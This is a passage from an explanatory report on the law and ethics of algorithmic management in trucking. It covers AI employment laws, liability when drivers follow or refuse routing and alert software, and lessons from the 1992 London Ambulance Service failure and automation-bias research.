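| **California's SB 947** | Yes | No | 1 July 2027 |

### What American states require

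California's "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947), signed on 30 September 2026, comes closest to the European rules. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

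This second rule goes further than the wording of Article 22 because it applies even when a manager makes the final decision. To corroborate a camera alert, the reviewer would in practice need to watch the footage or find independent evidence. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them.

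The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and employees will probably argue about it in court. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can seek punitive damages. A union agreement can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination.

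SB 947 covers fewer people and decisions than the version the governor vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed version would have covered independent contractors and nearly all employment decisions, including job assignments. SB 947 therefore does not protect a truck driver who owns the truck and works under contract, or an employee who keeps getting the worst loads because of a low score. A June 2026 draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), listed "deactivation" alongside discipline and dismissal, but both legal summaries of the signed law mention only discipline and dismissal.

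From January 2027, a separate California law, AB 1883, will ban AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions. It also has a safety exception, though lawyers are unsure how far it extends.

Most other state and city rules target discrimination. New York City requires an independent bias audit when employers use automated tools for hiring or promotion. Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including in discipline and dismissal, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI. Texas bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate. An employer could dismiss a driver because a camera mistook a sandwich for a phone without breaking any of these three laws, provided the camera makes that mistake equally often for everyone.

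### What a real review takes

Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. These are the workers' own accounts and may not be typical, but they suggest that a proper review beforehand would prevent many automated penalties.

The reviewer should start with the footage, including the seconds before the event, along with the truck's speed and the driver log. It helps to write down what the clip shows before looking at the driver's score or past record, since a reviewer who already expects carelessness will tend to see it. If the carrier has lost the footage, the alert alone is a poor basis for punishment.

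The driver should see the same footage and give an account before the manager decides. Drivers may know of something outside the camera's view, such as a child at the kerb or a load that had started to shift. The manager should also check the driver's account. The forward camera should show whether a car cut in, for example, and the workshop can inspect brakes that the driver says have been grabbing for a week.

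A reviewer who can only pass comments to someone else lacks the authority to change the outcome. Under the Platform Work Directive, the people who oversee automated decisions must be able to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Ordinary carriers would do well to adopt both rules. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the depot's average safety score has a reason to clear every driver, while a boss who questions every reversal gives the supervisor a reason not to clear any.

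Time is the hardest of these things to provide. At three minutes a clip, reviewing the 392 alerts from the ten drivers in the example would take almost 20 hours a month, so a fleet of 80 drivers would need a full-time reviewer just to watch the clips. A manager can save most of that time by sampling clips for coaching and keeping the full review for cases in which a driver could lose money or work.

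A manager must act on some alerts before making these checks. If a camera alert indicates that a driver is falling asleep, the manager should phone immediately and get the truck parked safely, even though the alert may be false. An unnecessary stop takes half an hour, while ignoring a warning could lead to deaths and count against the carrier in court. The manager can wait until the next day to decide whether the driver did anything wrong, after watching the footage and asking how many hours the dispatcher had scheduled that week.

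## Who is liable when a recommendation is followed or refused and something goes wrong?

Software can't pay damages or lose a licence, so liability for its recommendations falls on people and companies. The carrier usually pays first, whoever made the mistake. It may then try to recover some of the money from the vendor or a customer, and a regulator may also penalise it. A court will usually ask whether people acted reasonably, given what they knew or should have known, and whether their conduct caused the harm. Whether they followed or ignored the software doesn't settle these claims.

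Four invented cases involving Truck 12 show who may owe what to whom. They use American law, which varies by state, except where another country's rules are named.

### A followed route and a low bridge

The routing program sends Truck 12, which is 13 feet tall, under a railway bridge with 12 feet of clearance, and the driver follows the route past a warning sign. The collision damages the bridge, the truck and the food on board, and debris injures a motorist.

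The driver was probably negligent, because a reasonable driver reads the signs as well as the screen. The motorist can sue the driver, but will normally sue the carrier too. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The railway can claim for its bridge in the same way. The owner of the food has an easier claim, because a carrier is generally liable for goods damaged on an interstate trip even without proof of negligence, although the contract may limit the amount.

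The carrier may also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it gave drivers navigation software made for cars, or if the dispatcher never entered the truck's height. *Tuk v. U.S. Xpress, Inc.* (2021), a ruling by a federal court in Georgia, involved both kinds of claim. A woman died after two trucks, one of them driven for U.S. Xpress, hit her family's pickup on a motorway. Her husband and other relatives claimed that the company was liable for its driver's negligence, and that it had itself been negligent in hiring, supervising and keeping him, and in lacking proper policies on routing and trip planning.

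U.S. Xpress asked the judge to reject the second group of claims before trial, and she refused. The ruling shows that a crash can lead to a dispute about the carrier's trip planning as well as the driver's conduct, but it doesn't establish that the company's routing policies were inadequate.

### What the vendor may owe

If the program had the wrong clearance for the bridge, the carrier will want the vendor to repay it. The contract is the main obstacle. Software contracts between businesses commonly supply the product "as is", tell users to obey road signs, exclude lost profits, and cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the past year. Suppose a fleet pays $30 a month for each of its 200 trucks:

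cap = 200 × $30 × 12 = $72,000

If the bridge strike costs the carrier $500,000, the carrier or its insurer will bear at least $428,000 of it. American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, except in cases of fraud and, in many states, gross negligence.

The injured motorist never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't limit what the motorist can claim from the vendor. But the motorist would have to prove that the vendor was careless or that it sold a defective product, and American courts disagree about when software is a product.

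The closest comparison is a 1985 aviation case, in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the chart publisher Jeppesen after a cargo plane crashed into a mountain in Alaska. The chart accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure, and the court treated the chart as a defective product. A vendor that copies a wrong clearance from a public database could face a similar argument. The vendor would reply that the driver, unlike the aircrew, had a sign to read. Even if the motorist wins, the carrier may end up paying, because some contracts require the customer to reimburse the vendor for claims arising from use of the software.

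The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its developer as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Information on its own is not a product under the directive, so the directive doesn't cover an error in an e-book. But a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system is a component of that system. A wrong bridge height is harder to classify, but if it reaches the driver as part of a live navigation service, it is probably closer to the traffic data than to the e-book.

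The directive would still leave the carrier with most of its losses. Only natural persons can claim, so an injured motorist or Truck 12's driver could, but the carrier and the railway company could not. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as the truck, and pure economic loss, such as the lost profit from a delivery that never arrived. For those losses, the carrier would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law.

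Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes several rules that make claims against vendors easier. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if it doesn't. Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect arose after they sold the product, but vendors can't use that defence when the defect came from a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A routing vendor that learned about a low bridge in March and still hadn't corrected its map in September would be in a weak position.

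The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December, and many summaries get it wrong. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In October 2026, it described Germany as well on the way to putting the directive into national law and Spain as at an early stage.

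Software sold by subscription in 2025 and updated every month since doesn't clearly fall under either regime. Which one applies may depend on whether an update changed the software substantially enough to make it a new product.

Britain has not made this change. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that software should count as a product. Legal 500 reports that the consultation was to run until 14 January 2027, with a final report expected late that year.

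### A dismissed brake alert

At five in the morning, Truck 12's telematics system sends an alert about the brakes. A technician has seen three false brake alerts that month and clears this one without inspecting the truck. That afternoon, the truck fails to stop at a red light and hits a car.

Federal rules require carriers to inspect, repair and maintain their vehicles systematically. A carrier may not run a truck in a condition likely to cause an accident or a breakdown. If a driver reports a defect that affects safety, the carrier must repair it, or certify that it needs no repair, before the truck goes out again. The driver must also be satisfied that the truck is safe.

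An automated alert is not a driver's report, so the certification rule probably doesn't apply to it, but the general duties do. A jury could see the alert as a good reason to check the brakes. After three false alerts, a fourth is less likely to be true, but it is rarely reasonable to skip a short check on a part whose failure can kill someone.

The American judge Learned Hand put this reasoning into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

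*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss that accident would cause. Suppose a brake check costs $40, including the delay, and skipping it creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash that would cost $1 million. Skipping the check was negligent because its cost was less than the $1,000 expected loss it would have avoided.

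The formula resembles the repair rule, but *L* includes harm to other people as well as the carrier's own costs. A fleet that considers only towing and parts may therefore save money and still be negligent. Juries seldom do this calculation, and nobody knows *P* exactly, but lawyers can make the same argument in words.

The carrier would owe compensation to the people in the car for the technician's negligence. They could also sue the technician, but they are more likely to sue the carrier because it has the insurance. A regulator could take the truck off the road and fine the carrier. The vendor has a good defence because its alert was right. The earlier false alerts might give the carrier grounds for a complaint under its contract with the vendor, but they would not excuse the carrier from liability to the injured people.

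If the brakes had failed without any alert, the carrier could still be liable, because a missing alert doesn't replace an inspection.

Dismissing the alert matters only if it led to the harm. If the car had run the red light and Truck 12's brakes had worked properly, the technician's carelessness would not make the carrier liable for the crash.

Werner, the carrier whose software agent books delivery appointments, won a much larger case on causation in June 2025. A pickup had lost control on an icy Texas motorway, crossed the median and hit a Werner truck, killing a child. A jury blamed the trainee truck driver's speed and Werner's training and supervision of him, and with interest the judgment grew to about $100 million. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the judgment, finding that the pickup's loss of control, not the conduct of Werner or its driver, had legally caused the injuries.

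### Warnings about a driver that led to no action

In October 2022, a federal judge in Texas considered whether ignored camera alerts could help prove that a carrier was grossly negligent. The case, *Jezek v. R.E. Garrison Trucking, Inc* (FindLaw), concerned Steven Hare, who drove for a company with monitoring systems in all its trucks. Between October 2020 and January 2021, the system sent the company four alerts about Hare for following other vehicles too closely and one for a near collision. The company did not coach or retrain him. On the night of 29 January 2021, his truck hit the back of Jozey Jezek's pickup in a construction zone.

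Jezek also alleged that the company knew Hare had sped and followed other vehicles too closely in his earlier job, and had put him on probation for a year, four times the usual period. The company had also planned extra training, which he never received. The probation ended eight days before the crash. According to Jezek's evidence, a month after the crash the company assigned Hare safety videos because of a new alert, although the system had scored that incident as less severe than the five the company had ignored. This suggested that the company could have acted earlier.

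Gross negligence is hard to prove in Texas. The company's conduct must have created an extreme risk, and the company must have actually known of the risk and been consciously indifferent to it. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. If Jezek proved it, a jury could award exemplary damages to punish the company, in addition to compensation.

Judge Reed O'Connor refused the company's request to reject the claim before trial, because a reasonable jury could find the company grossly negligent, ordinarily negligent or not negligent at all. The ruling therefore establishes that a jury may consider such alerts, but it does not decide whether ignoring five of them is gross negligence. Jezek's case also relied on the concerns about Hare's past and the missing training.

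Judge O'Connor compared the facts with earlier Texas cases. Two speeding tickets in three years had not been enough to show gross negligence, but seven traffic citations, a warning letter and numerous disciplinary actions within three years had been enough to show that a driver was reckless or incompetent. These comparisons are hard to apply to camera records, because cameras can record more events in a month than the police would in a decade. Many of those events can be false alerts, so the count alone is weak evidence. A few clips of severe events that someone at the carrier watched and did nothing about would be much stronger evidence.

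If nobody opened the alerts, that may help a carrier against a claim of gross negligence, which in Texas requires actual awareness, although a jury can infer awareness from the circumstances. It helps much less against a claim of ordinary negligence. In the U.S. Xpress case, the Georgia court asked whether the employer "knew or should have known" that the driver posed a risk, and a company that pays for alerts and leaves them unread will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

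That court let the negligent supervision claim go to a jury on fewer incidents than in Jezek's case, and without any telematics data. The driver had been cited once for reckless driving, five years before the crash. While working for U.S. Xpress, he was cited for speeding in a construction zone and hit a pole in a car park. He was driving at 68 mph in a 70 mph zone when he hit the pickup, and the police officer at the scene didn't think he could have avoided the collision.

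Other judges have protected carriers. In *Alpizar v John Christner Trucking LLC* (2019), a federal judge recommended allowing a gross negligence claim against a driver to proceed, but rejecting claims that the carrier had been grossly negligent or had hired, trained and supervised him carelessly. A driver's bad conduct on the day of a crash does not prove that the carrier had warning of it.

In many states, a carrier can also keep evidence of poor supervision out of an ordinary negligence case by admitting that it must pay for the driver's negligence. Courts reason that the injured person will get the same compensation either way. The rule often has an exception for claims for punitive damages, which is one reason injured people try to prove gross negligence.

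A carrier without cameras gives up footage that could clear a driver, as in the case of the car that cut in front of Truck 12, and inspection reports, complaints and police citations can still put it on notice. Deleting footage after a crash is worse than having no cameras. If a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. In Jezek's case, there were no recorded alerts for Hare's first nine months, and the two sides disagreed about whether this was because he had driven well or because someone had deleted the data.

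### Tired drivers and impossible schedules

Some warnings give the carrier a duty to act immediately. Federal rules forbid a carrier from requiring or permitting a driver to operate a truck when fatigue has impaired the driver's alertness or is likely to impair it. This duty is separate from the limits on working hours. A routing program may correctly calculate that a driver has three legal hours left, but if a camera has detected drowsiness twice and the driver says he is struggling to stay awake, the dispatcher can't let him keep driving.

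A carrier also may not schedule a run that the driver could finish on time only by speeding. Suppose the software allows eight hours for a 560-mile trip, which requires an average of 70 mph. If the speed limit is 65 the whole way, the schedule is unlawful even if the driver never stops. The dispatcher who approved it can't blame the vendor's estimate, because the duty belongs to the carrier. Dividing the distance by the time would have revealed the problem.

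### Managers and customers in Britain and Australia

American federal law mostly regulates the carrier and the driver. British and Australian law also place duties on other people who influence a trip, including some who never see the truck.

A British company that carries other people's goods in heavy vehicles needs a standard operator's licence and a named transport manager. According to the Senior Traffic Commissioner's *Statutory Document 3*, the manager must be able to take "continuous and effective responsibility" for managing the transport operations. The manager must also be professionally competent and of good repute, which the Commissioner summarises as being trustworthy, honest and responsible.

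*Effective transport managers*, a post on the government blog Moving On, lists managing, auditing and reviewing compliance systems among the manager's tasks. Maintenance software is one of those systems. If Truck 12 were British, its transport manager would have to know that technicians were clearing brake alerts without looking at the truck, or at least have a way of finding out. A manager who is named on the licence and holds the qualification but leaves the decisions to a program doesn't have continuous or effective responsibility.

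Britain's traffic commissioners, who regulate operators, can suspend or revoke a licence and disqualify a transport manager. They can do this before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit requires that someone has suffered harm. But the rules aren't the same for every fleet, since a grocer that carries only its own goods can hold a restricted licence, which doesn't require a transport manager.

Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law, which applies everywhere except Western Australia and the Northern Territory, spreads responsibility most widely. Under its "chain of responsibility", everyone with a defined role in a trip must do what is reasonably practicable to make it safe. This includes the carrier, the person who schedules the trip, the companies that send and receive the goods, and those who load and unload them. Whether someone has such a role depends more on what they do than on their job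 title. The law also forbids requests and contract terms that would cause a driver to speed or drive while fatigued.

Suppose a supermarket's booking system offers a driver a delivery slot that starts in eight hours at a site 900 kilometres away. The driver would have to average 112.5 km/h, but heavy trucks may not exceed 100. In Australia, the supermarket, the scheduler and the carrier could all have breached their duties, and each is responsible for what it could influence. Executives have a separate duty to make sure that their company meets its duties. They have to check that the company uses scheduling software safely, so buying the software isn't enough.

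A vendor that only licenses the software is probably not a scheduler, but one whose staff or software agents plan a carrier's trips as a service might be.

| | United States, federal rules | Great Britain | Australia, national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager or scheduler** | The carrier has the main duty | The named transport manager can lose the right to do the job | Schedulers have their own safety duty |
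| **Customer** | Must not coerce a driver to break safety rules | Usually outside the licensing system | Senders and receivers of goods have their own safety duty |
| **Executives** | No general duty like Australia's | Their conduct can affect the company's licence | Must make sure the company meets its duty |

New South Wales has gone further by writing algorithms into its workplace safety law, but the main changes were not yet in force in June 2026. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* states that the act received assent on 18 February 2026 and that only the parts needed to prepare guidelines had started. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* adds that the regulator must consult the public before publishing those guidelines, and that the rest of the act can't start until at least a month after they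 are published.

The act defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, which is broad enough to include ordinary routing software. A business will have to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that work allocated by such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (McDonald, 2026) lists the risks a business must consider: excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive monitoring and unlawful discrimination. Union officials with an entry permit who suspect a breach will be able to require help inspecting a system, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.

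McDonald quotes the responsible minister, Sophie Cotsis, who said that when a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". But the act places the new duties on the business, which may be a company, so a depot manager would not automatically be liable for a bad schedule.

Despite the delay, a carrier whose software assigns dangerous workloads may already be breaking the law. SafeWork NSW describes part of the act as clarifying a duty of care that businesses already have. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Workplace Safety*, a legal commentary, concludes that employers can't avoid liability by blaming an automated system or its supplier.

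### A refused route that costs money

The routing program sends Truck 12 over a mountain pass. The driver reports ice, refuses the route and takes a longer road through the valley. Nobody is hurt, but the truck arrives four hours late and the customer charges the carrier a $600 late fee.

The carrier owes the customer whatever their contract provides for late deliveries. An employed driver normally owes the carrier nothing, even if the pass turns out to have been clear, because employers bear the cost of honest mistakes at work. The carrier might discipline the driver, subject to the rules on evidence and review already described. A self-employed driver's contract might allow the carrier to recover the late-delivery fee from the driver.

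Federal law limits how much pressure anyone can put on the driver. Drivers must use extreme caution in ice, snow or fog, and stop if conditions become dangerous enough. A carrier may not punish a driver for refusing to break a safety rule, or for refusing to drive because of a reasonable fear of serious injury.

A separate rule prohibits carriers, customers and freight brokers (companies that arrange transport) from coercing drivers. If a driver objects that a trip would break a federal safety rule, none of them may threaten to withhold work to make the driver go, or withhold it afterwards as punishment. If load assignment software gives worse loads to drivers who refuse trips, and counts lawful refusals, the driver on the icy road could lose work for obeying the law without anyone making a threat. Whether this would count as coercion may depend on whether someone at the carrier intended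 it or knew about it, so the carrier should leave lawful refusals out of the calculation.

The driver's position is weaker if the refusal had nothing to do with safety. An English dispute about a ship seems to mark this boundary more clearly than any American trucking case.

### The Hill Harmony

In 1994 the bulk carrier *Hill Harmony* twice carried cargo across the Pacific from Vancouver to Japan. It was on a time charter, in which a company hires a ship and its crew for a period and decides what work the ship does. The charterer pays by the day, and usually pays for the fuel, so a slow voyage costs it more. Whistler had itself hired the ship and acted as its owner in this dispute. It had chartered the ship to Kawasaki, which for a time chartered it to Tokai.

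Ocean Routes, a weather-routing firm, recommended a northern great circle route, the shortest path over the Earth's surface, and the charterers ordered the master, the ship's captain, to take it. On both voyages the master refused and sailed farther south along a rhumb line, which keeps a constant compass direction. *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, an article on the first court ruling, reports that his route made the first voyage about 7.7 days longer. At a hypothetical hire rate of $10,000 a day, the delay would have cost the charterers $77,000, plus the extra fuel.

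The Law Gazette reports that the master wanted to avoid heavy weather. The ship had suffered storm damage on the northern route the previous autumn, so his reason resembled a technician's distrust of software after one memorable error. The earlier damage didn't show that the recommended route was unsafe on these two voyages.

Kawasaki claimed compensation from Whistler for the lost time and fuel. The decisive terms of the contract required the master to make each voyage "with the utmost dispatch", meaning without unnecessary delay, and to follow the charterers' orders about the ship's employment. Whistler replied that choosing a route across an ocean was a matter of navigation, which the contract left to the master. It also relied on international shipping rules in the contract that protect a shipowner from liability for a master's errors in navigation.

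The arbitrators who first heard the dispute ruled for the charterers. The High Court overturned their award, and the Court of Appeal also ruled for the owners in *Whistler International Ltd. v. Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd. (The "Hill Harmony")* (1999). On 7 December 2000, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the award.

The Lords held that an order about which route to take is an order about the ship's employment. The charterers had paid for the ship's time, and a longer route used more of it. The master kept control of navigation, which concerns how the crew sails the ship safely. UK P&I's *Hill Harmony*, a commentary by a shipowners' insurer, explains that a master must follow routing orders unless they compromise the ship's safety, and must otherwise take the shortest and quickest route unless there are navigational reasons not to. The master can still change course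 to avoid danger, refuse to enter an unsafe port, or leave one that has become unsafe.

According to the case summary *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*, the shorter route was recommended and safe, and the master's sincere belief about its safety was not enough to bring his choice within the safety exception. The owners also could not rely on the protection for errors in navigation, because the master had disobeyed a commercial order rather than made an error of seamanship.

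The same distinction would apply to Truck 12. A driver who reports ice on the pass has a safety reason that someone else can check against weather and road reports, while one who simply prefers the valley road is overriding a commercial decision that belongs to the carrier. A driver who had an accident on the pass last winter falls between the two, and under the reasoning in *The Hill Harmony* would still need evidence of the road's current condition.

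This comparison is limited because *The Hill Harmony* interprets a contract between companies under English law, and a contract with different wording could leave the choice of route to the master. The Lords decided that Whistler was liable to Kawasaki, but did not decide that the master himself had to pay anything. Employment law and rules protecting drivers could lead to a different result for a trucker. The case also didn't involve injuries, so a court can't use it to decide who should compensate the victims if a master follows a recommended route into a storm.

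The Lords also treated the weather-routing firm's advice as binding only because the charterers, who had a contractual right to give orders, turned it into an order. If they had forwarded it for the master to consider, he would still have had to avoid unnecessary delay, but he would not have disobeyed an order. It can be similarly unclear whether a recommendation on a driver's tablet is an order or a suggestion, and a carrier that never clarifies this will have trouble proving that a driver disobeyed an order.

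The case also did not involve an emergency. The arbitrators judged the routes afterwards, with evidence about both voyages, whereas a driver on an icy road may have less than a minute to choose. Under the international convention on safety at sea, nobody may prevent a master from taking a decision that is necessary for safety in the master's professional judgement. An airline captain has similar protection in the air and shares responsibility for the fuel load before departure. If the master of the *Hill Harmony* had met a dangerous storm halfway across the Pacific, he could have turned south without asking the charterers.

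## How should responsibility be divided among managers, staff, customers and vendors?

Responsibility should go to the people who could have changed the result and who knew, or should have known, that it needed changing. A court can order a carrier to pay without identifying exactly who those people were, but if the carrier doesn't identify them either, the same thing will probably happen again.

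### Thirty seconds to approve a plan

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if they had some control over what happened and either knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing.

Suppose a dispatcher has to approve 60 routes between 5:00 and 5:30 a.m., which gives her 30 seconds for each. If a route has 20 stops, she has a second and a half per stop. If she rejects the route, she must plan another by hand while the driver waits.

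Thirty seconds is long enough for her to notice that the plan uses a truck she sent to the workshop last night. If she approves it anyway, she meets both conditions and deserves blame. But if the program has the wrong closing time for the ninth customer, she has no realistic way of finding out. Her control is also limited, because she can stop one route but not all 60, and she didn't choose the timetable. The manager who gave her half an hour to approve 60 routes had more control over the missed error than she did, and could have predicted it because that schedule left only 30 seconds per route.

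Lack of time doesn't excuse everything. If she had two hours and spent most of them on her phone, her ignorance is her own fault. If she had told the manager three times that half an hour was too short, he knew about the risk and should take most of the blame.

### How responsibility goes astray

In a 1980 article about government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In a fleet, an engineer may write the routing program, a clerk may enter the delivery hours, a manager may choose the settings and a dispatcher may approve the route. If the result is bad, each can truthfully say that it also depended on the others' work. Thompson argued for judging each official's own contribution, with allowance for ignorance and compulsion, and criticised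 blaming either whoever is at the top or the whole group.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that software that learns can create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it would do. A program that keeps learning from new data may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so blaming either seems unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. For example, a repair program that retrains itself every month might stop flagging worn brakes on one model of truck, for reasons its engineers discover only after an accident.

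Another failure is to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The dispatcher with 30 seconds is in this position because her name is on the approval.

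The problems these accounts describe need different remedies. A carrier can reduce the problem of many hands by recording who made each choice, and can avoid a moral crumple zone by investigating more than the last person's actions. Neither remedy would help much if nobody could have predicted what the software did.

Critics argue that there is no responsibility gap, because an organisation chose to use the software. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that people must define an algorithm's objectives, and that organisations choose where to use it and whether to carry out its suggestions automatically. Their subject is power at work rather than blame, but these choices support the critics' argument. A carrier may not know which brake faults a program will miss, but it knows that the program will miss some. If the carrier lets trucks leave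 without any other check, it has accepted that risk.

This reply is convincing about the organisation, which should have to explain the accident and put things right, but less so about individuals. The executive who bought the program may have asked sensible questions and received false answers from the vendor, and the manager who uses it may have opposed the purchase, so someone still has to find out who knew what.

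### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began relying on new software to choose which ambulance to send to each emergency. The service had about 300 emergency ambulances and received up to 2,500 calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes what went wrong over the next two days. The authority commissioned the inquiry, but it was also partly responsible for the events because it oversaw the ambulance service. The inquiry team criticised it as well.

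The software tracked each ambulance by radio, and crews pressed buttons to report whether they were available. When a call came in, the software proposed the nearest available ambulance. The person who took the call could accept the proposal if the ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient. Otherwise a specialist called an allocator chose one.

This worked only if the software had almost perfect information, and it often didn't. Radio messages failed to get through, crews sometimes pressed the wrong button, and one programming error had made the software skip every 53rd vehicle. For months, staff had compensated for such faults by correcting ambulances' status by hand and overriding poor proposals. They could do this because they kept paper copies of each call and because each of London's three divisions had an allocator working with a radio operator.

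On 26 October, managers took away the paper, rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators. They merged the three divisions into one citywide system and told staff to use only the ambulances the software proposed and to keep voice contact with crews to a minimum. People could still see that something was wrong, but they had lost most of their means of correcting it.

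The errors then caused more errors. As the software lost track of ambulances, it sent two to the same patient or chose one that was farther away than necessary. It produced warning messages faster than staff could deal with them, and older ones scrolled off the screen. Patients who had waited too long called again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes. Frustrated crews pressed buttons in the wrong order or took a vehicle other than the one assigned, which made the software's information even less accurate. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

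The inquiry found that the computer system had not failed in a technical sense on those two days, because it mostly did what its designers intended. It did crash on 4 November, after a programmer carelessly left in code that slowly used up its memory. The inquiry also reported that no coroner had found that a late ambulance caused a death, although newspapers had linked the breakdown to as many as 20 deaths.

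### Whom the inquiry held responsible

Two days after the failure began, the chief executive resigned, and Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, answered questions in Parliament. She blamed exceptional circumstances, including a sharp rise in calls, and said that ambulance teams had to understand that they "must press the buttons at the right moment" (Hansard, 1992). The service's managers had also kept blaming crews for deliberately misusing the system.

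The inquiry found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse, though it thought some had probably occurred and was only one of many causes. The extra calls came largely from people ringing again about late ambulances or reporting the same incident twice, and the service had carried fewer patients than on an average October day.

The inquiry put most of the responsibility on management. The chief executive had set the budget and the deadline without discussing them with the service's board. Suppliers who questioned the deadline were told it was not negotiable. In June 1991, the project team noted that it had six months for work that more usually took eighteen, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone followed this up. When the full system went live, it still had 81 known faults, two of which the service classed as severe.

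The board and the regional health authority had repeatedly accepted assurances that managers were fixing the problems, and neither ordered a full independent review. The lead supplier, a small software company, had taken on a project far beyond its experience and delivered late. But the inquiry believed no software company could have delivered a workable system in the time allowed.

By February 1993, Bottomley had changed her account. She told Parliament that the inquiry had found failures on all sides, and that her earlier explanation about the number of calls was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993). The board's chairman, Jim Harris, stepped down. In a radio interview described in Learning on Screen's *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), he accepted responsibility for the board's failure to deliver. But he argued that the board had acted properly by questioning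 managers, who had assured it that the system and staff were ready.

The early focus on crews and their buttons fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, and Harris's defence shows the problem of many hands. Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't fit, because the software followed fixed rules and several people had predicted its faults. The case supports the critics' reply, because managers chose to switch on a system they knew was unreliable and to remove the paper and radio contact that had kept it working.

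### Does accountability make people check?

Staff may check the software more carefully if managers tell them they will have to answer for their decisions. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, tested this with students on a simulated flight task. The students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

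*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. An automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but trying to make pilots accountable did not produce the same benefit. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case telling a careless technician that he is accountable would achieve little. Accountability also can't help anyone who has no way to check. The dispatcher with 30 seconds might worry more about the ninth customer's closing time, but she still couldn't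 look it up.

Accountability can also make people rely more on software. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 people online to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a loan application, where a lender might question it. Each person made a first estimate, received one that was 6% lower from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and could then revise their own.

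People deciding whether to sell gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.53 on the 0-to-1 scale that Logg and colleagues used, while those filling in the loan application gave it 0.72. The researchers think that people who expect to justify a figure favor algorithms because algorithms seem objective. A follow-up experiment supported this: people relied more on the algorithm, relative to the human, when they aimed to be objective than when they aimed to be accurate.

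Some participants also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000. This raised the algorithm's weight to 0.65 among people deciding whether to sell, but made no real difference on the loan application, where the weight was 0.70. The same information raised the human adviser's weight on the loan application from 0.58 to 0.79. One explanation is that people who expect to be questioned look harder at the 10% of cases where an algorithm is wrong, but are more forgiving of a person's errors.

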